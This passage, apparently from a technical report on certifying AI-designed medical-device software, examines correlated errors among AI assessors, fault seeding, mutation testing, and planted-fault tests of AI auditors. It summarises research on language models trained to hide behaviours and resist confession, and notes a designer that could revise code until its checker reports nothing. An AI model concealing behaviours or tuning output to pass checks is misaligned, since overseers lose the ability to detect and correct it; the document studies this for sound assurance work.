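The evidence is mixed on whether a notified body could avoid most of these problems by buying A1 from a company unconnected to the designer. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

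Ghanem explains why a vendor's name is a poor guide, by listing what two systems can have in common:

| What the systems share | What can follow | Does a different vendor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what normal code looks like, and the same poisoned files | Usually not |
| Model ancestry, such as a common base model | Nearly identical errors | Only partly |
| Training procedure and safety training | The same habits when judging | Mostly |
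| Tools, prompts and reference material | The same configuration faults | Not by itself |
| Method of checking | A trained checker with a trained designer's blind spots | No |
| The specification they check against | Errors in the specification pass every check | No |

Separate organisations don't guarantee independence either. Under the engineering standard IEEE 1012, those who verify a system should be technically, managerially and financially independent of those who build it. A manufacturer and a notified body can meet all three conditions and still license the same model, perhaps through two suppliers that sell it under different names. The conditions address the danger that a colleague or paying client will influence the reviewer, which used to be the main one. They don't address faults that both organisations miss because they use the same model. At the least, the notified body needs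 to know which models the manufacturer used and to remeasure the coincident-failure ratio whenever either side updates its model.

Diversity can still help. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, mixed groups captured more of the possible gain than single-model groups, though still less than half of it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models and small open ones were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, so adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to. But on the same benchmark, the three best models alone gave the right answer slightly more often than the mixed panel of eleven, 93.3% against 91.5%. On a second benchmark the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A certifier has to look at the escape rate, which depends on the assessor's miss rate as well as on the covariance. In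 the earlier example, where the average miss rate was 20%, an independent assessor let through 2.0% of cases. A correlated assessor with half that average miss rate and the same ratio of 1.9 would let through about 1.9%.

Code analysers and proof checkers offer a bigger change, since they don't share a language model's assumptions. Ghanem argues that their weakness is coverage, because each finds only the kinds of fault it was built to find. A memory checker, which watches a running program for attempts to read or write outside its assigned memory, will never report that the pump keeps dosing after the sensor fails if the program makes no such attempt. For the faults they cover, these tools are the closest a notified body can get today to Littlewood and Miller's forced diversity.

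People could assess the designs instead, but their errors are correlated too, as Knight and Leveson's students showed. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators is equivalent to four to six independent ones, about twice the figure for the panel of nine models. This comparison may favor the humans, because Kohli scored everyone against the majority view of 100 people, so differences in how models and people read a sentence were counted as errors by all the models.

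Ghanem replies that what matters is whether a human engineer misses the faults that the AI designer makes, not how correlated people's errors are with each other. One would expect less overlap between a person and a model, he argues, because they learn in different ways. He treats that overlap as something to measure for each pair, like A1's ratio, since an engineer who also thinks of the circle that passes through all three points would miss the fault too.

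## How planted faults measure an assessor, and what they assume

To measure A1's miss rate, the notified body needs software in which it already knows where some of the faults are. The most direct way to get it is to plant them. A planted fault, also called a seeded fault, is a known defect that engineers insert to see whether an assessor finds it. Calculating the coincident-failure ratio also requires planted faults, because the ratio is divided by the miss rate on them.

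### Mills's error seeding

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method in 1972. It works like a fish count. Biologists release 100 tagged fish into a lake, and if a later catch includes half of them, they assume it also includes half of the untagged fish. Mills treated planted faults as the tagged fish.

Suppose engineers plant S faults in the pump's software. A1 finds s of them, along with n natural faults that were already there. If A1 finds natural faults at the same rate as planted ones, the total number of natural faults is about

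nS/s.

With S = 100, s = 90 and n = 45, the software had an estimated 50 natural faults, of which about 5 remain unfound. Someone must first confirm that the 45 are real, because false alarms would inflate the estimate.

Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, states the main assumption that the planted faults represent the actual ones. If A1 finds 90% of planted faults but only 60% of natural ones, the 45 natural faults it found come from a total of 75, and 30 remain instead of the 5 that the 90% rate would imply. The notified body would see the same three counts whether or not the assumption held.

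*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an early test of the method's assumptions, using 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers planted one error at a time, which gave 408 faulty programs, and measured how long each ran on average before it failed. Some planted errors and some natural ones were extremely hard to find. The researchers took this as support for the view that the two kinds are about equally difficult, but their average difficulty could still differ. Errors of the same type also varied a lot in difficulty, and occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one.

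### How many faults a measurement needs

Even with representative faults, a small test proves little. From here on, n is the number of planted faults in a test. If A1's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound on m is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 faults without a single miss.

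| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed if A1 misses none | Faults needed if A1 misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers apply to one population of faults. If the notified body recognises 20 kinds of dosing fault and plants 15 of each, a perfect score puts the overall miss rate below 1%, but it puts the miss rate for any single kind only below 18%. Putting every kind below 1% would take a perfect score on nearly 6,000 faults in total.

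Running A1 ten times on each of 30 faults does not give 300 independent trials. If A1 can't identify why a fault is dangerous, it will probably miss it in all ten runs. In the extreme case, the extra runs add nothing, and 30 faults without a miss give a bound of 9.5%. Three hundred small variations on one fault aren't independent trials either. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often A1's verdict on the same fault changes.

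The bound also covers only faults like those in the test. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic grader that decides from archived records whether an AI agent has done an office task correctly. The grader accepted none of the 26 corrupted records designed from the rules alone, which would put its miss rate below 11%. But it missed 14 of 39 corrupted records from an outside source, or 36%. Testing more records of the first kind would have lowered the bound without revealing the problem.

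### Mutation testing

Planting hundreds of faults by hand is slow, so software engineers automate it. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program by fixed rules, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", altering a constant or deleting a statement. Each changed version is called a mutant. A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. Developers judge the tests by their mutation score, which is the share of mutants they kill.

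Suppose one line of the pump's software stops dosing when the last glucose reading is more than 10 minutes old. One mutant stops at 10 minutes or more, a second stops at more than 11, and a third never stops. Tests with readings 5 and 20 minutes old kill only the third mutant, so the developers also need tests with readings close to 10 minutes old.

Now suppose the pump records ages only in multiples of five minutes. The second mutant then behaves exactly like the original, so it contains no fault. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant, and no algorithm can recognise every one. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. If the notified body left them in the test, a perfect assessor would rightly ignore them but appear to miss 5–20% of faults, so it could not meet a target of 1%.

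### Whether artificial faults predict real ones

Mutants are mostly tiny changes, while real faults can be complicated. The usual defence of using mutants is the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests good enough to catch simple faults will usually catch complex ones too.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they took the existing tests, added one that exposed the fault, and checked whether the larger set also detected more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. Of the other 95 faults, 32 needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and the researchers found no obvious kind that would work for the remaining 63.

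Some of that agreement arises because a test that runs more of the program catches more real faults and more mutants. The mutation score rose in 94% of comparisons where the added test ran new lines of code, but in only 59% where it did not. When Just and colleagues allowed for how much code the tests ran, tests that detected a real fault still killed significantly more mutants than tests that did not.

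Other studies differ on how close the match is. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. Only 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. Part of the gap from 73% probably comes from the stricter standard, which also considered how many tests failed and why. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), based on almost 15 million mutants at Google, found evidence that mutants are coupled with high-priority real faults. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults, but that hand-planted faults were harder to detect. A test with hand-planted faults could therefore make A1 look worse than it is.

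These results support using mutants to choose between two sets of tests. Mills's estimator relies on the stronger assumption that planted and natural faults are detected at equal rates, which a correlation doesn't establish. The studies also measured tests that run the code, but an assessor that reads code might notice a planted fault because it contradicts a nearby comment, while a natural fault may come with a comment that repeats the same mistake.

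### Faults planted by AI

Language models can plant more varied faults than fixed rules can. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 851 real Java bugs. It measured how often the tests that reveal a real bug also catch mutants, which are versions of the same code with planted faults. The rate was 76% for AI-made mutants and 44% for rule-based ones, although the best rule-based tool reached 67%. The AI-made mutants were also more likely to be duplicates, to behave the same as the original or to fail to compile.

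In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) raised the rate to 93% on 1,991 bugs. Their system showed the model similar bugs from a collection of 130,000, and they also trained it on mutants that behaved like real bugs. But this is a fairly loose measure. A stricter one, the Ochiai coefficient, compares the tests that fail because of the mutant with those that fail because of the real bug:

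number of tests that fail for both / √(number that fail for the mutant × number that fail for the bug).

If a bug makes 4 tests fail, a mutant makes 9 fail, and 3 tests fail in both cases, the coefficient is 3/√36, or 0.5. Identical sets of failing tests would score 1. The improved system averaged 0.38, so a typical mutant behaved quite differently from the bug it was meant to imitate. People wrote most of the bugs in such collections, so the results aren't evidence that the mutants resemble an AI designer's faults.

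Even less is known about faults in neural networks. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), it remains unclear whether mutants of these networks represent real faults. If the pump used a neural network to calculate doses, the notified body would have little basis for applying Mills's estimator.

The planter's knowledge of the assessor can matter even more than realism. Kiele and colleagues asked five models to plant subtle faults in short Python programs that came with a few basic tests. An attempt counted as successful if the faulty program passed the basic tests but failed a much larger set.

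| Planter | Successful attempts, HumanEval programs | Successful attempts, MBPP programs |
|---|---|---|
| AI that could see the basic tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| AI that could not see them | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The same basic tests looked fairly good or nearly useless depending on who planted the faults. Which figure is relevant to the pump depends on how the AI designer works. If the designer never sees A1's reports, faults planted without knowledge of A1 are a reasonable model of the designer's own faults. But if the manufacturer runs A1 and lets the designer revise the software until A1 reports no faults, the faults that remain are those A1 misses. The notified body would then need a planter with the same access to A1 as the designer.

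### Defects from real projects

Another way to get representative faults is to collect real ones. The 357 faults that Just and colleagues assembled became the first version of Defects4J, a widely used collection of historical defects. They searched project histories for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and found 1,179 candidates. They kept a fault only if the old version compiled, a test failed before the fix and passed after it, and the fix could be separated from unrelated changes. So the collection contains only faults that somebody noticed, fixed and could reproduce. It leaves out unnoticed faults, the kind for which an assessor of dosing software is most needed.

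The main weakness of using these faults to test an AI assessor is contamination. The faults and their fixes are public, so a language model may have seen them in training. Suppose A1 remembers half of the test items and catches all of those, but misses 40% of the rest. Its measured miss rate would be 20%, but it would miss 40% of the faults in the pump's new software.

Testers have three partial remedies:

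- **Secret items.** A proficiency-testing provider can keep its material unpublished. But if A1 runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the items at the first test.
- **Fresh items.** Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used 41 problems from programming contests held between 1 March and 9 June 2026, dates they chose to fall after the end of the model's training data. Such items lose their value once a newer model has trained on them.
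- **Rotated items.** The provider retires items after use and writes new ones. A frozen version of A1 can't learn from a test, so old items are still good for checking that its behaviour hasn't changed. A new version needs new items, about 300 of them for the 1% bound.

Besides contamination, public collections have the problem that items labelled as sound may contain faults. Xie and colleagues had AI coding agents write extra tests for programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted as correct. One agent's tests found faults in 589 of the 20,375 programs, and the tests from five agents together found faults in 906, or 4.4%. If a notified body used such programs as its sound items, it would count a correct report of one of these faults as a false alarm.

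The researchers' own answer key also needed correcting. For each test, they took the expected output to be the one that eight accepted human solutions agreed on. When they checked the first agent's findings against a larger pool of 80 accepted programs, the majority output matched that of the program reported as faulty in 125 cases, all but two of them on a single problem. The researchers withdrew those findings. People then reviewed a sample of 202 of the remaining findings and overturned none. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of wrong findings, and the researchers' slightly more cautious formula gives 1.87%. However, some of the sampled findings concern the same problems, so the number of independent trials may be lower than 202.

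### Where the regress returns

Unpublished real faults are scarce, so a provider that needs 300 new faults for each version of A1 will probably ask an AI to plant them. It may also use AI to remove equivalent mutants and decide whether A1's reports describe the planted faults. Each of these AI systems can distort the measured miss rate.

| Job given to an AI | Possible error | Effect on A1's measured miss rate | Check that doesn't need another AI |
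|---|---|---|---|
| Planting faults | It plants only faults that models like A1 notice | Too low | Compare with natural faults found later |
| Removing equivalent mutants | It keeps some harmless changes | Too high | Keep only changes that make a test fail |
| Removing equivalent mutants | It discards subtle faults as harmless | Too low | Run a sample of discarded items on many inputs |
| Grading reports | It accepts a vague warning as a find | Too low | Require an input that triggers the fault |

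*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) shows how accurate the filtering can be. For the three most common kinds of mutation in each of Java and C, the AI judged between 83.5% and 100% of cases correctly. This accuracy is useful to developers, but an error rate of several per cent is too high for a test meant to establish a miss rate below 1%.

*Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system in which two AIs take turns, one planting faults and the other writing tests to catch them. This can improve both, but if they share a base model, they may both miss the same kind of fault, which would then never enter the test.

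The provider can confirm many planted faults by running the software on a bench, regardless of which AI planted them. This ends the regress for those faults, but it doesn't show which faults are missing from the set. A gap planted in a hazard analysis can't be checked by running software, so a person has to confirm that the omission matters.

### Testing the checker

Engineers can also test the program that does the grading. Veritas, a system published in November 2026, uses AI to write a checking program for each task. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, wanted to compare these programs with the official checkers of existing benchmarks, but first they had to find out which official checkers they could trust. They built cases whose correct verdicts they expected to know, and set five conditions:

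1. The checker accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some cases and rejects others, which rules out a checker that always gives the same verdict.
3. When the researchers delete one check from it, at least one case exposes the loss.
4. People examine every case with an unexpected verdict and decide whether the case or the checker is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

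The third condition applies mutation testing to the checker itself. Suppose a checker for pump software tests the hourly dose limit, the stop after a sensor failure and the alarm. Engineers try it on three versions of the software: a correct one, one that exceeds the dose limit and one with a silent alarm. If they delete the sensor check, all three verdicts stay the same, so these cases can't show whether the checker tests for sensor failure. A fourth version that keeps dosing after the sensor fails would show this. The method can't reveal a missing check, such as one for the first hour after the wearer replaces the sensor, because there is nothing to delete.

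Zhang and colleagues applied all five conditions to two of the four benchmarks on which they compared checkers by running tasks. On the other two, including Terminal-Bench, they left out the third and fifth. For Terminal-Bench, they made 133 altered solutions by cutting the reference script short or corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but on closer examination 34 of those still met every requirement of the task. The tests therefore missed 10 of the 99 solutions that were actually wrong, or about 10%. The 34 valid solutions are like equivalent mutants, and counting them as faults would have raised the measured miss rate to 33%.

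The official checkers had serious weaknesses, even those that experts had written carefully. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the checker gave full marks to a reference solution from which the researchers had removed a block of changes. In another benchmark, τ²-bench, an agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of 146 tasks.

An AI auditor did part of this work by reading the checkers' code and proposing cases the checkers would judge wrongly. It reported 723 suspected defects for the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. A second AI tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The researchers ran test cases for 70 suspected defects, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Results for the other 32 were inconclusive, mostly because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' set-up.

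The researchers tested the auditor on one checker written to be correct and one with a planted defect. It reported nothing wrong with the first and found the defect in the second. By the earlier formula, catching one planted fault in one trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. The confirmed defects don't depend on trusting the auditor, because the researchers ran a case for each and saw the checker give the wrong result. Running the cases removes false alarms but doesn't reveal any defects the auditor missed, so the counts are minimums.

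## What planted-fault tests of AI assessors have found

Four large tests have counted how many planted faults AI assessors find. Each resembles part of a notified body's work: checking a model that predicts risks to patients, judging a study plan, looking for behaviour that a system conceals, or finding dangerous faults in code. None of the tests used insulin-pump software.

### Flaws in models that predict stroke outcomes

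Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find faults in medical models without seeing how they worked inside. Using patient records from a large stroke trial of the 1990s, they trained eight models of four kinds to predict death or disability from 25 facts about each patient. They then made three flawed copies of each model, which gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. Each copy had a different kind of flaw:

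- **Under-prediction for a subgroup**, such as too low a risk for women who had lost half of their field of vision.
- **A reversed risk factor**, such as a predicted risk that falls with age.
- **An implausible step**, such as a sudden jump in risk when systolic blood pressure passes 159.

Most of the flaws were large. The steps and under-predictions moved the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

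GPT-6 Astra could only send invented patient records to a model and read its predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws, and a program compared its reports with the planted flaws under rules fixed in advance. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 flawed models, of which it caught 23. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 1% to 20%. It missed the smallest of the reversals.

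A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the planted flaws found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw it had to look for, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the test doesn't show what the model would find without being told what to look for. The ability to find flaws without that guidance is the main reason to use a language model instead of a script.

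GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed. To pass, an effect had to move the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25. This failure rate overstates how many problems the AI invented, because many of the failed reports described real effects that were smaller or affected fewer patients.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
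|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but below the size threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all of the 412 small effects were steps in models built to predict in steps. A typical step would raise a risk of 50% to about 54%. So 15% is a better estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra invented a problem, and even some of those 164 reports may be true of a narrow group of patients that the check didn't cover. However, Liu and Yang sorted the failed reports after seeing the results, and they set no lower limit on what counted as a small effect. About an eighth of the small steps were under 0.05, too small for any clinician to care about.

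The results for clean models are more worrying. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, with an average of 17 per audit, compared with 10 for flawed models. In the flawed models, it listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. In the clean models, the first item passed the check in just 6 audits and described something absent from the model in 11, so a busy reviewer who read only the first item could be misled. A notified body doesn't know in advance whether a model is clean, so it would have to run the check on every report. This would take little effort, because the check needs only more queries to the model.

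### Flaws in experiment designs

No program can check whether an experiment would support its conclusion. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models judge this, using 1,858 pairs of experiment designs from 981 machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted each original design, about 1,000 words long, and then made a flawed copy by changing typically 2% of the text. One kind of flaw lets a method use test data that it should not have seen. The model being tested reads both designs and picks the sounder one. It gets credit only if it picks the original in both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 25%.

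Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Claude Fable 5 did about as well. Fable 5 refused to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its headline score uses Opus 5's answers for those. If refusals count as errors, its score is 73.5%.

Some models' choices depended heavily on the order in which the two designs were presented. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its choice changed with the order in nearly half of the pairs. Models that got only one order right usually did so when the original came first. In 92% of such cases, Opus 4.6's reasoning for the correct choice identified the planted flaw, but it still picked the flawed design when the order changed. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often noticed a flaw and then excused it as standard practice, or mistook extra detail for rigour. Opus 4.6 had planted these flaws itself, so a model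 that can write a flaw may still misjudge it.

A difficulty filter lowers all the scores. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved in both orders, so Opus 5's published score of 78% covers only pairs that the panel had not solved in both orders. If, for illustration, they removed one pair for every two they kept, and Opus 5 would have solved 98% of the removed pairs, its score on the full set would be about 85%.

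The filter also tends to keep bad pairs. If a change doesn't harm the experiment, a good judge has no reason to prefer the original, so the panel is likely to fail the pair, which keeps it in the benchmark. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). Only 66% of the reviewed pairs were valid where three strong models had all failed, compared with 93% where at least two had succeeded. Some of the 22% of pairs that count against Opus 5 are therefore probably invalid. Only one person reviewed each pair, and reviewers often rejected a pair because they thought the changed design was a defensible alternative.

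The reviewers preferred the original design in 59% of cases before learning which one it was. This figure is not a fair human baseline, because the sample contained extra hard pairs and reviewers could answer "unclear".

A notified body has a harder task than the models did, because it receives one study plan with no sound version to compare it with. When models scored each design separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 did best, giving the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

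### Hidden behaviours in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults in 56 language models by training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit its behaviour. A weaker method showed the models only good answers, and a stronger one also penalised confessions.

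An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each of the 56 and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Another AI judged whether any guess was right. The investigator always had a chat interface, and in most conditions one additional tool:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
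| Summaries of conversations by another auditing AI, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Two of these tools made the investigator worse. The honesty tool led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads. With Petri's summaries, the investigator recognised models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it recognised models that conceal a concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. It relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own.

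How the models were trained mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and received the weaker concealment training. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. For these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that nobody knows which training method best resembles how a real hidden behaviour would arise. A notified body therefore wouldn't know which of these success rates to expect.

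A stronger investigator would probably do better. The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because nine wrong guesses aren't penalized if the tenth is right. The only human comparison is an earlier exercise with a different model, in which three of four teams found the hidden objective.

### Vulnerabilities in open-source programs

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours, without human help, searching open-source programs for planted vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit). According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities and patched 43. The announcement at one point describes the 43 as 68% of the vulnerabilities found, but they are 68% of all 63 and 80%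 of the 54. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* had given the number planted as 70 before the organisers recounted. That correction alone lowered the miss rate from 23% to 14%.

The 14% also pools the results of all seven systems, counting a vulnerability as found if any of them found it. The system from Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, found 28, so it missed 56%. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by finalists and organisers, attributes most of the gap between the teams' scores to reliability. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems of Trail of Bits and another leading team partway through. The 56% therefore reflects engineering failures as well as limits on what the system could recognise.

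Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions. The AI systems together found 22 that fuzzing missed, most of them in tasks that showed which code had recently changed. The organisers had made many of the other vulnerabilities easy to find because they wanted to test patching.

A system could prove a vulnerability by submitting an input that made the program misbehave, which the organisers could check by running it. Most teams were right in over 80% of these submissions. The systems also had to judge 13 warnings, 5 of them false, in the format that code-analysis tools use. The winning system endorsed 2 of the 5 false warnings, and the system that judged the warnings most accurately got 10 of the 13 right. Five false warnings are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

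Patches can pass automatic tests and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues later had two AI agents repair the same vulnerabilities: Claude Code, a general coding agent, and a simple patching agent from the winning team's system. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, human experts judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the patching agent's to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by limiting how many times an endless loop could run.

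The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Mills's formula would put the total number of these vulnerabilities at 25 × 63/54, or about 29, which leaves only 4 undiscovered in the 54 million lines that the systems analysed. That is very hard to believe, so the planted vulnerabilities were almost certainly easier to find than the real ones.

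### Later results with stronger models

Models have improved greatly since August 2025, but nobody seems to have published a test of a newer one on DARPA's 63 vulnerabilities. The results of such a test would be hard to interpret, because the organisers are making the challenges public and newer models may have trained on them.

There is more evidence on real software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a separate review written partly by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected results from across the field. Independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When a system using the freely available model DeepSeek V4 Pro checked one company's code, 94.5% of its reports proved true.

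These figures are the share of reported faults that are real, not miss rates or false-alarm rates. An assessor that reports nine real faults and one imaginary one scores 90%, whether the program contains 10 faults or 1,000. Lbath and colleagues chose this measure because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system misses in real software.

Their review contains indirect evidence about older methods. Where the age of the faulty code is known, finders reported severe vulnerabilities at least a decade old 6 to 11 times as often in 2026 as in 2025. Human reviewers and fuzzers had had ten years to report those faults. Future models may likewise reveal faults that Mythos Preview missed.

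### How the four tests compare

| Domain | Who planted the faults | Miss rate | False alarms | Human or simple-tool comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke prediction models (Liu and Yang) | A program, with three kinds of flaw | 4% (1 of 24 models) | Problems listed in 21 of 24 audits of clean models; 15% of checkable reports not found in the model | A purpose-written script missed none |
| Experiment designs (Ebadian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% of pairs wrong in at least one order (Opus 5) | Not measured, since one design in each pair was always flawed | No fair human baseline |
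| Hidden behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Researchers, by training on AI-written text | 42% with the best tool, 64.5% with chat alone | Not measured, since wrong guesses cost nothing | None on the same models |
| Software vulnerabilities (DARPA) | The organisers, mostly by hand | 14% for seven systems together, 56% for the runner-up | The winner endorsed 2 of 5 false warnings | Fuzzing missed 46% |

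The researchers chose how hard to make the faults and used different assessors, so the table doesn't show that AI assessors are good at assessing medical models and bad at finding hidden behaviours. Liu and Yang made most of their faults large, Ebadian and colleagues discarded the easy ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist discovery. The assessors ranged from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model.

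### Claims that a certifier could make

Suppose the insulin pump used a prediction model to calculate doses, and the notified body wanted GPT-6 Astra to audit that model. Liu and Yang's results would support the claim that GPT-6 Astra misses at most about 20% of large flaws of three named kinds, in models with a few dozen inputs. That evidence is too weak to justify approving a dosing model. It does justify using the AI to propose problems and a program to test each one, along with a script to check for any kind of flaw that engineers can define in advance.

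*Tampered ML* is more useful for choosing between assessors than for relying on one. It also supports repeating any comparison with the order reversed and distrusting a verdict that changes. If the notified body has only one clinical study plan, the AI's objections are a good basis for questions to the manufacturer, but a favourable verdict is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

A clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose 10% of the models that manufacturers submit have one, and the investigator never reports one in a model that has none. With the best tool's miss rate of 42%, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 4.5%. With the average miss rate of 78% for the hardest group of models, it falls only to 8%. The notified body could report that it searched for hidden behaviours and which tools it used, but not that the model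 has none.

The DARPA final supports a stronger claim about individual findings. When a system supplies an input that triggers the fault, the notified body can run that input instead of trusting the system. The final also suggests that several systems together miss much less than one. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so much of that benefit probably came from differences in the systems' engineering, including differences in which programs made them crash.

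### Faults that nobody planted

None of the tests used faults that an AI designer had made by accident, so they provide only the denominator of the coincident-failure ratio. They don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would miss mistakes made by the AI that designed the pump.

The planted faults were also all changes or additions. Nobody deleted a requirement from a specification, such as the rule for the first hour after the wearer replaces the sensor, to see whether an assessor would notice the gap. Engineers could test this by removing one hazard from a hazard analysis that experts consider complete and asking A1 what is missing. The experts would first have to agree that the hazard belongs there, and the reviewers in Ebadian and colleagues' study often disagreed about such things.

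Most of DARPA's vulnerabilities made a program crash, hang or break a security rule that a tool could detect. Software can deliver ten times the right dose without doing any of these. The flaws in Liu and Yang's test produced wrong numbers with no other symptom, but their models had no memory of earlier inputs, whereas a pump's error may depend on a sequence of readings over several days.

Faults that arise only when modules are combined are missing too. Suppose one pump module reports the age of a glucose reading in minutes and another expects seconds. A 20-minute-old reading then looks 20 seconds old, and the pump keeps dosing. Each module matches its own description, so an assessor that reads them separately could pass both.

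All four tests assumed that the assessor's own tools worked. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave AI agents a calculator that returned a wrong result in 15% of calls. Models often used the right number without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. When the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, for example, one model used 6. Several models sometimes repeated a calculation in arithmetic problems, but none did in a chemistry task that supplied the same calculator along with values they could not work out themselves. A1 would likewise be unable to work out the right value if a faulty test bench sent it a wrong measurement of the delivered insulin. An automatic record of its work might not help either. In the same study, agreement between automatic labels and human reviewers on whether an agent had checked its tool was only 0.29, on a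 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

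## Whether human reviewers stay independent of AI findings

UKAS and DAkkS let a certifier use A1's findings as advice, as long as a person makes the final decision. That person improves detection only by finding faults that A1 missed, but has usually read A1's report before starting to look for them.

### Automation bias and loss of practice

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to people's limited attention, which people withdraw from whatever the machine seems to be handling well. Ghanem adds that Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, that training did little to prevent it, and that people became more vigilant when the machine's reliability varied.

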